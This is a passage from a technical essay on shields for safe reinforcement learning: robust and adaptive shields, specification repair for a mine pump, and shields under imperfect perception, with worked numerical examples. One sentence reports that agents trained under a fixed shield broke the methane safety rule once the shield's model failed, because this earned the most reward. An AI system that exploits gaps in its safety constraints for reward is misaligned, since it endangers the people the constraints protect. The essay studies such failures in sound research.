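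Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the argument behind this bound in their proofs. It runs as follows:

1. Imagine two runs side by side, one in the model and one in the real environment, which start in the same state and follow the same policy.
2. As long as the two runs have been identical, the policy chooses the same action in both. It is then possible to draw the two next states in such a way that they differ with probability at most η.
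3. Over T steps, the probability that the runs have differed at any point is at most Tη.
4. If they have never differed, either both contain a violation or neither does.

If the model's error is 0.001 per step, the real risk over 200 steps can exceed the modelled risk by at most 0.2. A shield that keeps the modelled risk at 0.01 therefore guarantees only that the real risk is at most 0.21. The difference can come fairly close to this bound. If the model gives an accident a probability of 0.001 at every step and the real probability is 0.002, the risk over 200 steps is 33% instead of the expected 18%.

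In other cases the bound is very loose. For the tank with a real probability of 0.3, η is 0.1 and T is 3, so the bound is 0.3, but the risk rose by only 0.019. The bound is most useful as a warning about long runs, because keeping the same assurance over ten times as many steps requires a model with a tenth of the error.

### A missing transition

A designer can watch the environment for a long time and still miss a possible transition. Suppose the valve has opened 300 times and has never stuck. If it stuck independently with probability q each time, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when q is about 0.01. So the designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the valve sticks less than about once in 100 openings. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next 200 openings would be more than 85%.

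More trials lower this limit but never bring it to zero. After 20,000 trials without a failure, it is still about 0.015%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that, without some further assumption, an interval estimated from samples cannot prove that a transition is absent.

The usual assumption is that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, p_min. If the observed transitions almost certainly account for more than 1 − p_min of the probability, then almost certainly no other transition exists. With p_min = 0.01, a few hundred trials are enough to rule out a given transition with reasonable confidence. With p_min = 0.0001, it takes about 30,000. But samples cannot confirm the assumption, because a valve that sticks once in a million openings would violate it and almost certainly not stick during the trials.

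Designers who know that valves sometimes stick can also add that transition to the model without having observed it. But if the model allows the valve to stick open forever, no absolute shield exists, because opening the valve is never safe and a tank that never opens its valve may run dry. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this dilemma for sensors and actuators in general, where leaving out failures is too optimistic and assuming that they always happen is too pessimistic to be useful. The survey recommends giving such failures a small probability, but the shield then loses its absolute guarantee.

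### A missing variable

An error in the model is especially hard to notice when every number is right on average. Suppose the rise in the tank's level depends on the water pressure in the mains. On one day in five the pressure is high, and the level rises by 2 litres every second that the valve is open. On the other days it rises by 1 litre per second. An engineer who records many seconds from many different days will find that the level rises by 2 litres in 20% of those seconds, as in the model.

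The model's risk of 0.008 is calculated by treating the three seconds after the valve opens as independent, but in reality they are either all fast or all slow. Opening the valve at 94 litres therefore causes an overflow on every high-pressure day, so the actual risk is 0.2, 25 times the modelled figure.

This model is missing a state variable for the pressure. It already includes every transition, and more samples would only confirm its probabilities. The bound Tη doesn't help either, because on a high-pressure day the real probability of a fast rise is 1 rather than the model's 0.2, so η is 0.8.

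To repair the model, the designers would have to suspect that pressure matters, install a pressure gauge and double the number of states in the model, which would enlarge the tank's game from 602 to 1,202 states. An absolute shield avoids the problem here because its model already allows a rise of 2 litres in any second, so it bars the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, whatever the pressure. In general, an absolute shield tolerates a missing variable as long as its model allows everything that can happen at any value of that variable.

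### A shield for a whole set of models

Designers who know that their model may be wrong can compute a shield for many models at once. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this with a robust MDP. For each state s and action a, a robust MDP has a set 𝒫(s, a) of probability distributions over next states instead of just one. The agent chooses actions, and an imaginary adversary chooses the distribution from the set that is worst for the agent.

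Let β(s) be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can guarantee from state s against this adversary. It equals 1 if the run has already violated the specification, and otherwise satisfies

β(s) = min over a of [ max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. From these values the designers build a shield that keeps the worst-case probability of a violation over the whole run at or below a chosen limit p. (To do so, it keeps account of a violation budget, the probability of a violation still allowed for the rest of the run.)

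The proofs resemble those for ordinary shields. Every policy that the shield permits stays within the limit p in every model in the set. Under some conditions, the shielded agent can also perform almost as well as the best policy that is safe in all of them. Interference is again minimal only relative to the designers' assumptions.

An absolute shield's proof holds for every MDP that fits its list of possible transitions, whatever their probabilities. When designers know something about those probabilities, they can use robust MDPs to narrow this set of MDPs, so the shield can permit more actions.

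Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learn the set from samples. For every state, action and next state, they count how often the transition occurred and compute an interval that contains its true probability with high confidence. If the tank's level rose by 2 litres in 10 of 50 recorded seconds, a 95% interval runs from about 0.100 to 0.337. The worst-case risk of opening the valve at 94 litres is 0.337³ ≈ 0.038, so a shield with a risk limit of 0.01 forbids the action.

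A shield built on the point estimate 10/50 = 0.2 would permit the same action. If the real probability were 0.3, about 8% of samples of this size would give an estimate of 0.2 or lower, and a shield built on any of them would permit too much. The interval guards against such unlucky samples. However, if the real probability is 0.2, the robust shield will typically forbid the action until the engineer has recorded about 2,800 seconds, even though the action is within the limit.

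The intervals also have to be correct simultaneously, which makes each of them wider. A tank with 100 levels and two actions has 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 conceivable transitions. To be 95% sure that no interval is wrong, the designers can allow each one only a 1 in 400,000 chance of being wrong. If they already know which transitions are possible, about 500 remain, and the allowed chance rises to 1 in 10,000. Knowing how the tank works can therefore save a good deal of data.

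### How robust shields performed

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four ways of getting a model for the shield:

| Shield | What it is built on |
|---|---|
| Known model | The true probabilities |
| Point estimates | The observed frequency of each transition |
| Robust, known transitions | Intervals, plus a correct list of the possible transitions |
| Robust, unknown transitions | Intervals, plus a correct value for p_min |

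The experiments used three environments, each in two variants. In the first, an agent fills a media buffer and must not use its fast download action too often. In the second, it crosses a 15 × 15 grid with bombs and sometimes slips sideways. The third is a version of Pac-Man on a 7 × 10 map, where the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost. It must avoid the ghost with a probability of at least 95%, or 50% in the variant where its moves also slip. The learned models used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, with an overall confidence of 95%. Each experiment ran with three random seeds.

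The shields built on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. Both kinds of robust shield met the requirement wherever the researchers could build them. With few samples, they earned less reward than the shield with the true model, but the gap narrowed as the samples increased. With very few samples, as in the slippery Pac-Man, no shield existed because the intervals were so wide that no policy met the limit in every model.

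A bound in the same paper helps to explain the lost reward. It applies when all models in the set have the same possible transitions. Here η is the largest distance between the true probabilities and any model in the set, and H is a limit on the expected number of steps before a run has either violated the specification or become permanently safe. The bound also needs a very cautious policy that beats the required level of safety by a margin κ in every model. An agent can make any policy that is safe in the real environment acceptable for the whole set by following the cautious policy instead in a fraction

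r = ηH / (κ + ηH)

of its runs. With H = 200 and κ = 0.05, this fraction depends on η as follows:

| η | Share of runs given up to the cautious policy |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 80% |
| 0.0001 | 29% |
| 0.00001 | 4% |

These are upper limits, and an agent may find a better compromise, but they show that a small uncertainty can lead to large losses in a long task.

The experiments are better evidence against point estimates than for the exact guarantee of robust shields, which is better supported by the proof. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, so a single violation lowers the measured safety to 93%. Fifteen episodes can reveal a shield that fails often, but they are too few to confirm that a shield meets a 95% requirement, let alone the 99% that one of the grid tasks demanded.

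The proof relies on sampling every action in every state, which the researchers could do easily in a simulator. In a real tank, an engineer would have to open the valve at 97 litres repeatedly to learn what happens. The proof also needs a lot of data. The Pac-Man model has 4,624 states even with the coins removed, so 20,000 samples per state-action pair would mean more than 92 million samples for each action.

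### When the change comes after the samples

These experiments tested all four shields in the simulator that produced the samples, so they covered errors from limited data but not errors from changes in the environment. The 95% confidence also applies only to the environment that produced the samples. If that environment later changes, the set may not contain the changed version.

The level did not rise by 3 litres in any of the 20,000 seconds recorded with the tank's old pump. An ordinary 95% interval for the probability of that transition would run from 0 to about 0.02%, and a designer who relied on p_min or on a list of known transitions would exclude the transition. With the new pump and no outflow, it happens every time. More samples from before the change would only have narrowed the interval, moving its upper limit further from the new probability of 100%.

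The missing variable causes a similar problem. If an engineer records 10,000 seconds on randomly chosen days, the interval for the probability of a 2-litre rise is about 0.192 to 0.208. The upper end gives a risk of 0.208³ ≈ 0.009 for opening the valve at 94 litres, so a shield with a risk limit of 0.01 permits it, although the real risk is still 0.2. With only 50 records, the interval would have been wide enough for the shield to forbid the action, so collecting more data has made the tank less safe in this case.

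Robust shields do cover some changes. The adversary in a robust MDP may choose a different distribution after every history, so the guarantee survives an environment that keeps changing, provided that its probabilities stay inside the set at every step. Designers who expect a change can therefore widen the set by hand, beyond anything in their samples. How far to widen it is a judgement about the future of the tank, and each extra bit of width restricts the agent from the first day, whether or not the change ever comes. If the designers of the tank's absolute shield raise the maximum inflow in its model, the highest level at which the agent may open the valve falls:

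| Maximum inflow in the model | Highest level at which the agent may open the valve |
|---|---|
| 2 litres a second | 93 litres |
| 3 litres a second | 90 litres |
| 10 litres a second | 69 litres |
| 33 litres a second | None: no shield exists |

With a new pump of 3 litres a second, the agent loses only 3 litres of its range, and the shield stays in force because its model now allows a 3-litre rise. At 33 litres a second, the agent could safely open the valve only when the tank is empty, and the specification forbids an empty tank.

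## Can a shield keep up while the environment changes?

An adaptive shield, which changes its model or specification during operation, can avoid the drawbacks of a permanently wide model. If the tank's shield could detect when the level began to rise by up to 3 litres a second, it could keep the limit for opening the valve at 93 litres until the new pump arrived, then lower it to 90.

Researchers have tried four ways of building a shield that adapts as the environment changes: re-estimating the probabilities in the model, tightening numerical bounds in a safety proof, inferring hidden properties of the physical world, and rewriting the logical specification.

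### Re-estimating probabilities

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent collects the missing data while it learns its task:

1. A program counts how often each action in each state leads to each possible next state.
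2. Every 1,000 episodes, the program turns the counts into a model and computes a new shield from it.
3. The shield permits an action if, according to the model, the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. (It ignores risks the agent has already taken.) If no action passes, it permits those within one percentage point of the safest.
4. On 5% of steps, the agent ignores the shield and picks at random from all actions, so that it also gathers data about forbidden ones.

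The designers can use the counts to estimate each transition's probability as either a single number or an interval. With intervals, they can build a robust shield, which uses the worst case, or an optimistic one, which uses the best case. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, only the optimistic shield permits it.

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations in five simulated environments and repeated each run 100 times. In one environment, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With their standard robust adaptive shield, it was unsafe in about 4%, similar to the 4.5% with a shield that used the true probabilities. But the agent earned an average reward of only 8.27 with the adaptive shield, compared with 19.86 with the shield that used the true probabilities.

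Robust shields did not always produce safer policies. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the agent found an imperfect route early on and visited it often. The intervals there narrowed, which made the route look safer than unexplored alternatives, so the robust shield kept the agent on it. An optimistic shield would let the agent try the alternatives, but it also treats almost every action as safe until it has data to the contrary.

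The best time between updates also varied. This table gives the share of episodes in which the final policy was unsafe.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Predator | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 10.5% | 11.0% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 8.2% |

Frequent updates made the aircraft less safe. They made the agent safer near the gravity well, but its reward there fell from 12.92 with the slowest updates to −2.32 with the fastest. Each update also effectively gives the agent a new environment to learn. In three of the five environments, the agent's reward dropped after the first update and took time to recover.

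None of these environments changed during the experiments. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the true probabilities stay the same, so their shield adapts as it learns more about a fixed environment. In a changing environment, its old counts would make its estimates slow to adjust. Suppose the tank's program has recorded 10,000 seconds, and the level rose by 2 litres in 20% of them. Then the mains pressure increases, and the probability of a 2-litre rise jumps to 80%. After another 1,000 seconds, the estimate is only 2,800/11,000, or about 25%. The estimated risk of opening the valve at 94 litres is then about 0.016, while the real risk is 0.8³ = 0.512.

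The designers could discard old records, but the intervals would then widen again and make a robust shield more restrictive.

### Tightening bounds inside a proof

A designer can also prove a shield safe for a whole range of values and let the shield narrow the range as measurements arrive. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain this with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. If the train is at position x with speed v, and its brakes are certain to slow it at a rate of at least b, it can stop in time as long as

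x + v² / (2b) ≤ e.

Before each control cycle, the shield checks whether the train could follow the proposed command until the next cycle and still be able to stop. If not, it applies the brakes fully.

The designers don't know exactly how the train responds to commands. They assume that a command u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If full braking is the command −B, the guaranteed braking rate is

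b = θ_min · B − φ_max,

where θ_min is a lower bound on θ and φ_max an upper bound on φ. The safety proof contains these bounds as symbols, so it remains valid whatever numbers the shield later puts in their place, provided that the numbers are true bounds.

Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres a second and B is 1 m/s². With cautious initial bounds of θ ≥ 0.6 and φ ≤ 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.5 m/s² and the shield must reserve 400 metres for stopping. If measurements then establish that θ ≥ 0.9 and φ ≤ 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.85 m/s², and the shield becomes more permissive without a new proof because it only has to reserve 235 metres.

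Each measurement contains random noise, so any bound derived from it might be wrong. The designers limit the total probability of error, for example to one in a million, and every update uses up part of that limit. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² and each update may be wrong with a probability of one in 100 million. A bound based on one measurement needs a margin of 0.56 m/s². Averaging 100 measurements reduces the margin to 0.056 m/s². After 100 such updates, the shield has reached the limit and keeps its current bounds.

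Feng and colleagues also guard against selective use of the data, such as an agent measuring its brakes ten times and keeping only the most favourable reading. Their framework lets the agent learn how to weight measurements, but the weights may not depend on the measured values, and no measurement may count in more than one control cycle.

Four case studies demonstrate the framework, but its main support is the proof. The proof applies to an environment if the initial assumptions are true, the train moves according to the designers' equation for some constant θ and φ, and the measurement noise has the distribution they declared.

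The word "constant" matters because the shield only ever tightens its bounds. Suppose rain reduces θ from 0.95 to 0.65 while φ is 0.05. The brakes now slow the train at 0.6 m/s², so it needs 333 metres to stop. The original shield reserved 400 metres, which would have been enough, but the updated one reserves only 235, so the train overshoots by nearly 100 metres. Loosening the bounds when the rain started would not guarantee safety, because the train might already be too close to stop.

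The framework can handle a quantity that varies if the designers can bound how fast it varies. In another example, the track has an unknown slope whose effect on the train's acceleration can change by at most a known amount per metre. The shield measures the effect at one place and loosens its bound as the train moves away. If the effect can change by 0.0002 m/s² per metre, an upper bound of 0.05 m/s² becomes 0.15 m/s² after 500 metres. In principle, the same approach would work for deteriorating brakes, if someone could bound how fast they might deteriorate.

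### Inferring hidden physical properties

When friction, mass and gravity all vary, writing an equation with a few unknown constants may be impractical. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, learn the form of the equation from data instead. They first train a set of neural networks on 1,000 recorded episodes. Each network g_i maps a state and an action to a possible contribution to the next state, and the prediction is a weighted sum:

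predicted next state = b₁ · g₁(s, a) + … + b_k · g_k(s, a).

The networks don't change during operation. A program recalculates only the weights b₁ to b_k, using a quick least-squares calculation on recent transitions. The weights for a slippery floor differ from those for a rough one, and both the agent and the shield use the new weights immediately.

The shield samples several actions from the agent's policy, predicts the result of each and calculates how far the robot would be from danger. It then subtracts a margin for prediction errors, set by conformal prediction, which uses past errors to estimate how large the next one might be. With 99 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, for example, the margin is the 98th smallest error. An adaptive version adjusts the margin as recent errors grow or shrink.

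Suppose the shield predicts that an action will leave the robot 12 cm from an obstacle, and the error margin is 5 cm. The shield subtracts the margin twice, because its predictions for both the robot and its surroundings may be wrong, and permits the action with 2 cm to spare. If the margin were 7 cm, the shield would reject the action. When none of the sampled actions passes, the shield chooses the one with the best score.

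Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks each, such as reaching a goal among obstacles. They drew new values for gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction in every episode. These ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and from 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the harder tests, which also had more obstacles. The shield, combined with a change to the training objective that discourages risky actions, balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true hidden values. The shield increased the time per episode by 5% to 45%. Each result comes from only three training runs, but the combination did well across all the tasks.

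The accompanying theorem is weaker than those for fixed shields. It says that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + r(1 − δ),

where δ is the permitted failure rate for predictions and r is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how often the shield fails to find a safe action. With δ = 2% and r = 0, the theorem still allows an average of 20 unsafe steps in 1,000. With r = 10%, it allows 118. Nothing in the theorem limits r.

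The theorem also assumes that the error margins remain correct with probability 1 − δ, which is doubtful just after a sudden change, when most of the recorded errors come from the old environment. The experiments don't test this case because the hidden values changed only between episodes. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if users trust the guarantee when its assumptions don't hold or if the training data cover extreme conditions poorly.

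### Repairing the specification

Sometimes a change in the environment contradicts a logical rule in the shield's model. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and must stop when methane is present, because a spark could cause an explosion. The specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the shield must provide as long as those assumptions hold.

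- Guarantee 1: G(highwater → X pump)
- Guarantee 2: G(methane → X ¬pump)
- Assumption: G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane)

The last line means that high water and methane never occur together. (A further assumption is that two consecutive steps of pumping clear the high water.) If high water and methane do occur together, the guarantees require the pump to be both on and off at the next step, so the shield's behaviour is undefined.

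A separate checker watches for broken assumptions. When it detects one, it pauses the agent and starts a repair:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what just happened. Here it can delete the rule that high water and methane never coincide.
2. A synthesis program checks whether any shield can still provide all the guarantees. In the mine none can.
3. The synthesis program produces an example of how the environment could force a violation, and the learning program weakens the guarantees until this no longer counts as one. It may have to repeat this step several times.
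4. The synthesis program computes a new shield from the repaired specification.

For the mine pump, the repair changes guarantee 1 to G(highwater ∧ ¬methane → X pump), so the pump doesn't have to run unless the water is high and there is no methane.

| High water | Methane | Original rules for the next step | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Pump on or off | Pump on or off |
| Yes | No | Pump on | Pump on |
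| No | Yes | Pump off | Pump off |
| Yes | Yes | Pump on and off (impossible) | Pump off |

The researchers trained agents in a simulated mine where the assumption held, then evaluated them in one where it sometimes failed. Agents with the adaptive shield followed the repaired rules in every run. One fixed shield enforced both original guarantees when it could and otherwise let the agent act freely. Its agents kept the pump running at high water in every evaluation run, but broke the methane rule. This behaviour earned the most reward in the simulation. The example shows how a learning agent may use the freedom it gets when a shield's model fails.

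The researchers measured the adaptive shield's success against the repaired guarantees, so its perfect score shows that the method found and enforced this repair, but not that the mine was safe. In the simulation, methane lasts for more than four steps about 32% of the time. At the fastest inflow, the water can rise from the high-water mark to the maximum level in four steps, and the repaired specification doesn't count this as a violation.

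A second experiment used a modified version of the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step. In the evaluation, oxygen fell by two units per step once 48 of the 64 units remained. A trip to the deepest divers and back takes 46 steps, so it normally uses 46 units. With the faster loss, it would use 76, more than the submarine can carry.

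The repair kept the oxygen rule but removed the requirement to rescue divers at two of the four depths. The submarine then never ran out of oxygen, whereas the fixed shields failed in almost every episode. Its average reward was 58.8, compared with 75.6 when the shield had the repaired specification from the start.

### Who should approve a weaker guarantee?

In the mine, the repair program could have weakened guarantee 2 instead, so that the pump has to stop for methane only when the water is not high. The resulting shield would make the pump run in methane whenever the water is high. This repair would still satisfy the soundness theorem, which requires that the new specification allows the observed run, that a shield for it exists, and that its assumptions and guarantees are no stricter than the old ones.

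The researchers chose the other repair because they judged pumping in methane to be highly dangerous. That judgement is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of mines rather than on the logic. If every milder repair fails, the procedure can produce a guarantee that is always true and therefore forbids nothing.

I think a program should be free to weaken assumptions but not guarantees. Weakening an assumption makes the shield guard against more possible events, so if the program weakens it too far, the agent loses some useful actions. Weakening a guarantee makes the shield accept something the designers originally classed as a violation. Whoever is responsible for the people in the mine should decide whether to do that, and the program can help by listing which rules it would change, as it did in Seaquest.

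Waiting for approval is also risky, because the water keeps rising. The practical solution is for the responsible person to rank the guarantees before deployment. The program could then immediately apply any repair that follows the ranking and hold other repairs until somebody approves them. A ranking won't cover every conflict, and may be wrong in circumstances nobody considered, but it at least records the responsible person's judgement.

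### Harm before anyone notices the change

An adaptive shield can respond only after something unexpected has happened, and by then it may be too late. With the new pump, the first tank reading that the old model rules out may come when the agent can no longer keep both the overflow rule and the wear rule. Computing the correct shield at that point doesn't help, because the tank is already outside that shield's winning region.

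Specification repair ensures that the current state lies in the winning region of the new specification, but it does so by weakening the guarantees as far as necessary. For the tank, it would have to give up one of the two rules.

*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on what can happen in this interval. The researchers trained a robot to cross a 10 × 10 grid with 16 holes. Its shield used a learned model to predict one step ahead, and the robot never fell in while the model was right. The researchers then made the floor slippery, so that each action moved the robot one square further. The shielded robot began falling into holes in the episodes immediately after the change, and this continued until the program had collected 1,000 new samples and retrained the model.

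Their remedy was stricter limits during the transition. If the robot ends up one square away from its predicted position, the shield also forbids every square within one square of a hole. It removes this extra margin only when the model has predicted 800 steps in a row correctly. Over 50 trials, the average rate of unsafe states was 0.77% without a shield, 0.0156% with an ordinary shield and 0.0018% with the extra margin. Robots with the margin still reached an unsafe state in 40% of the trials. The margin also starts only after the first wrong prediction, so it cannot help if the robot lands in a hole on that step.

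Pausing the agent, as the repair method does, works when doing nothing is safe. A paused robot on a grid stays where it is, but a paused aircraft is still flying, and a tank with its valve open keeps filling. The pause can also be long, because searching for a repair can be slow when the specification is large. A simulator can hold the environment still until the search finishes.

For systems that can't safely stand still, designers can provide a fallback controller. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent never breaks its safety constraints if a shield replaces every unsafe action with one from such a controller. They also use simulated futures to choose the replacement that best serves the task, and their agent performed well despite shifts between simulation and deployment. But the proof assumes a suitable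 controller and a correct safety model, and the shield doesn't account for future changes in the environment.

A fallback therefore needs its own model, but that model can be much cruder. Full braking stops the train in any weather, provided the brakes achieve an assumed minimum deceleration. If that minimum is 0.3 m/s², a train travelling at 20 metres a second needs 667 metres to stop. The fallback will work only if the shield kept at least that distance in reserve before the weather changed. To prepare for a sudden change, an adaptive shield must therefore be as restrictive as a fixed shield with a wide model, unless it can rule out the change.

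### Learning about danger from a safe distance

Shields are meant to keep agents away from danger, but this also keeps agents from collecting data about the danger. A robust shield cannot distinguish an action shown to be risky from one with no data, so it may block a harmless action forever for lack of evidence. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' environments, an agent with a shield built on point estimates almost never left the area around its starting point.

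Brorholt and colleagues let their agent sometimes ignore the shield because, without this exploration, it stopped trying new actions once the shield had found an acceptable route, and in two environments it missed better ones. The shield's restrictions don't apply on those exploratory steps. Suppose the shield forbids a quarter of the actions in each state. An agent that picks at random from all actions on 5% of steps then takes a forbidden action on 1.25% of all steps, and has a 72% chance of taking at least one in 100 steps. Brorholt and colleagues accept that some violations may occur during training, but that would be unacceptable for many real systems.

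A shield can also fail to recover because it has too little useful data. In two of the 50 trials by Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues, the robot did not settle on a working policy after the floor returned to normal. The robot kept entering unsafe states because its model was faulty, and the short episodes produced no data that could correct the model.

The conflict is less severe if the model lets the agent apply what it learns in safe situations to dangerous ones. The train can learn about its brakes by braking gently far from e, because the equation θu + φ applies everywhere. The robots of Kwon and colleagues can likewise learn about friction in an open space and use the result near an obstacle. A table of separate probabilities doesn't allow this, so the agent has to visit each state to learn about it. But if the wheels lock under full braking, measurements from gentle braking will be misleading,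 and this may become clear only when the train needs to stop.

### What remains fixed

Every adaptive shield can change only what its designers made changeable. Even in the Seaquest experiment, the specification already included a variable named "faster_rate" for oxygen that runs out faster than usual, along with an assumption that it would never become true. The program repaired the specification by deleting part of that assumption. The designers had foreseen this type of change, and the program could not have handled a change that the variables could not express.

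Each method has a different difficulty with the new pump. Re-estimating probabilities cannot add a 3-litre rise that is missing from the graph. A proof with adjustable bounds covers the pump only if the initial upper bound on the inflow was at least 3 litres and the shield hasn't tightened it since. Inferred weights may predict the faster rise well if the training data included similar pumps, but could be far off otherwise. Specification repair can delete the assumption about the inflow, but perhaps only when the level is already too high.

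All four methods also rely on the labels or measurements they receive. The table lists what each may change and what else it assumes.

| Method | What it may change | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Re-estimating probabilities | The probabilities of known transitions | The transition graph is complete, and the true probabilities stay the same |
| Tightening bounds inside a proof | Bounds on unknown quantities, which can only become tighter | The equations, initial bounds and noise distribution are right, and the unknown quantities are constant or vary within known limits |
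| Inferring hidden physical properties | The weights that describe the current dynamics, and the margin for errors | The trained networks can represent the new dynamics, the error margins stay reliable, and a safe action is among those sampled |
| Repairing the specification | The logical assumptions and, if necessary, the guarantees | The existing variables can express the change, the checker detects it in time, and somebody has decided which guarantee should give way |

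## What happens when the shield misreads the state?

A shield with a complete specification and a correct model can still fail if it receives the wrong label for the current state. Suppose the hot water tank's gauge reads 5 litres low. When the tank holds 96 litres, the gauge shows 91, and the shield lets the agent open the valve because 91 is below the limit of 93. The wear rule then keeps the valve open for three seconds, so the level can reach 102 litres, which exceeds the tank's capacity of 100.

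The readings don't reveal the error, because a constant error in the gauge leaves every change in the level correct. They still rise by at most 2 litres a second, as the model allows. A gauge that reads 5 litres high can instead cause the tank to run dry. When 2 litres are left, it shows 7, so the shield lets the agent close the valve for three seconds. Up to 3 litres can drain in that time.

The designers could correct a state reading if they knew its exact error, but they usually know only roughly how large the errors are. Many robots estimate their state with a neural network that classifies camera images, and its mistakes can be large and irregular.

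### Acting safely in every possible state

The common remedy is to give the shield a set of states the system might be in, and to permit an action only if it is safe in all of them. Suppose the gauge shows 92 litres and is never wrong by more than 4, so the true level is between 88 and 96. Opening the valve is safe at 88 but not at 96, so the shield blocks it. With this gauge, the agent may open the valve only when the reading is at most 89, down from 93, and close it only when the reading is at least 8, up from 4.

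The guarantee now depends on the error bound. If the gauge reads 5 litres low, a true level of 94 appears as 89. The shield checks only levels from 85 to 93, so it permits the opening, and the level can reach 100.

A wider set of possible states protects against larger errors, but it can leave the agent with no permitted action. If the gauge fails completely, the level could be anything from 1 to 99 litres. Opening a closed valve might flood the floor, and keeping it closed might empty the tank, so the shield forbids both. Researchers call an agent in this position *stuck*. Unless it can safely stop and wait for help, it needs a fallback.

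### Narrowing the set with memory

A shield that stores earlier readings can often use them to rule out some possible states. Suppose the valve is closed and the gauge, which is accurate to within 4 litres, shows 88. The level is between 84 and 92. A second later the gauge shows 92, which on its own would mean 88 to 96. But the level cannot have risen while the valve was closed, so it must be between 88 and 92, and the shield can let the valve open.

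Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) build shields on this kind of tracking in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They model the environment as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which one observation may fit several states. At each step, their shield updates the *belief support*, the set of all states that are possible given the actions and observations so far. The shield permits an action only if, whatever observation follows, the agent can still satisfy the specification from every state in the new set.

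The update needs a list of the possible transitions and of the observations each state can produce, but not their probabilities. If the specification only names states to avoid, the list must include every real transition but may also contain extra ones. If the agent must also be certain of eventually reaching a goal, the list has to be exact. Carr and colleagues include a goal in their specifications because it keeps the agent out of dead ends, where a shield might have to block every action.

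They tested the method in six grid worlds. In one, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it starts or how far each move takes it. It observes only whether it has reached a trap or the exit. Averaged over the six tasks, a standard learning agent broke the specification in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without a shield and in none with one. Giving an agent the belief support without the shield did not keep it safe.

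The agent can sometimes narrow the set of possible states by looking around. In another task, it has to escape from a faster robot that it can see only at close range. In one run, the shield ruled out moving south or east because the robot might have been there, and the agent scanned the whole grid instead.

The simulators matched the shield's model, so the absence of violations confirms the proof and the software but is little evidence of how the shield would perform with real sensors. The method also treats a state with a probability of 49% the same as one with a probability of 0.01%. This is a serious problem with neural networks, which can occasionally mistake almost any state for any other. If every reading is possible at every level, a reading never removes a level from the set. Designers who use neural networks therefore tend to settle for a set that *probably* contains the true state.

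### Calibrating the set

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) choose the set by conformal prediction, which Kwon and colleagues used to set error margins. The paper's case study is a system that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway, with a small wheeled robot in a simulator in place of the aircraft. The robot has 15 safe states, each combining one of five distances from the centre line with one of three headings.

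A simple version of the method works like this:

1. The designers collect images with known states that they did not use to train the network.
2. For each image, they record the probability that the network gave to the true state.
3. They find a threshold that about 95% of these probabilities reach, say 0.08.
4. For each new image, the set contains every state to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.08.

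If the network gives four states probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, the set contains the three most likely, and the shield permits only actions that are safe in all three. As long as new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set contains the true state at least 95% of the time.

Scarbro and colleagues used 15% of their 5,500 images for calibration, then calculated the outcomes using a model of the whole system. Raising the required probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway, but it also enlarged the sets, so the robot got stuck more often. Compared with a robot whose shield used the network's single best guess, the robot was more likely to finish its run at 95% but less likely at the higher settings.

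The guarantee is weaker than the 95% suggests. Scarbro and colleagues would like to prove that each permitted action is safe with at least the chosen probability, but they present this only as an aim. They leave a guarantee for a whole run to future work, except for agents that have perfect perception and never get stuck. Their proof for those agents doesn't apply to the robot in their case study.

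The obstacle to the one-step guarantee is that the calibration images show randomly chosen positions, whereas a working robot sees the positions to which its own actions lead. Suppose a camera system reads the tank's level, and its sets contain the true level 99% of the time when the tank holds less than 90 litres but never when it holds more. If only 4% of the calibration images show a tank that full, the overall success rate is

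0.96 × 99% + 0.04 × 0% ≈ 95%,

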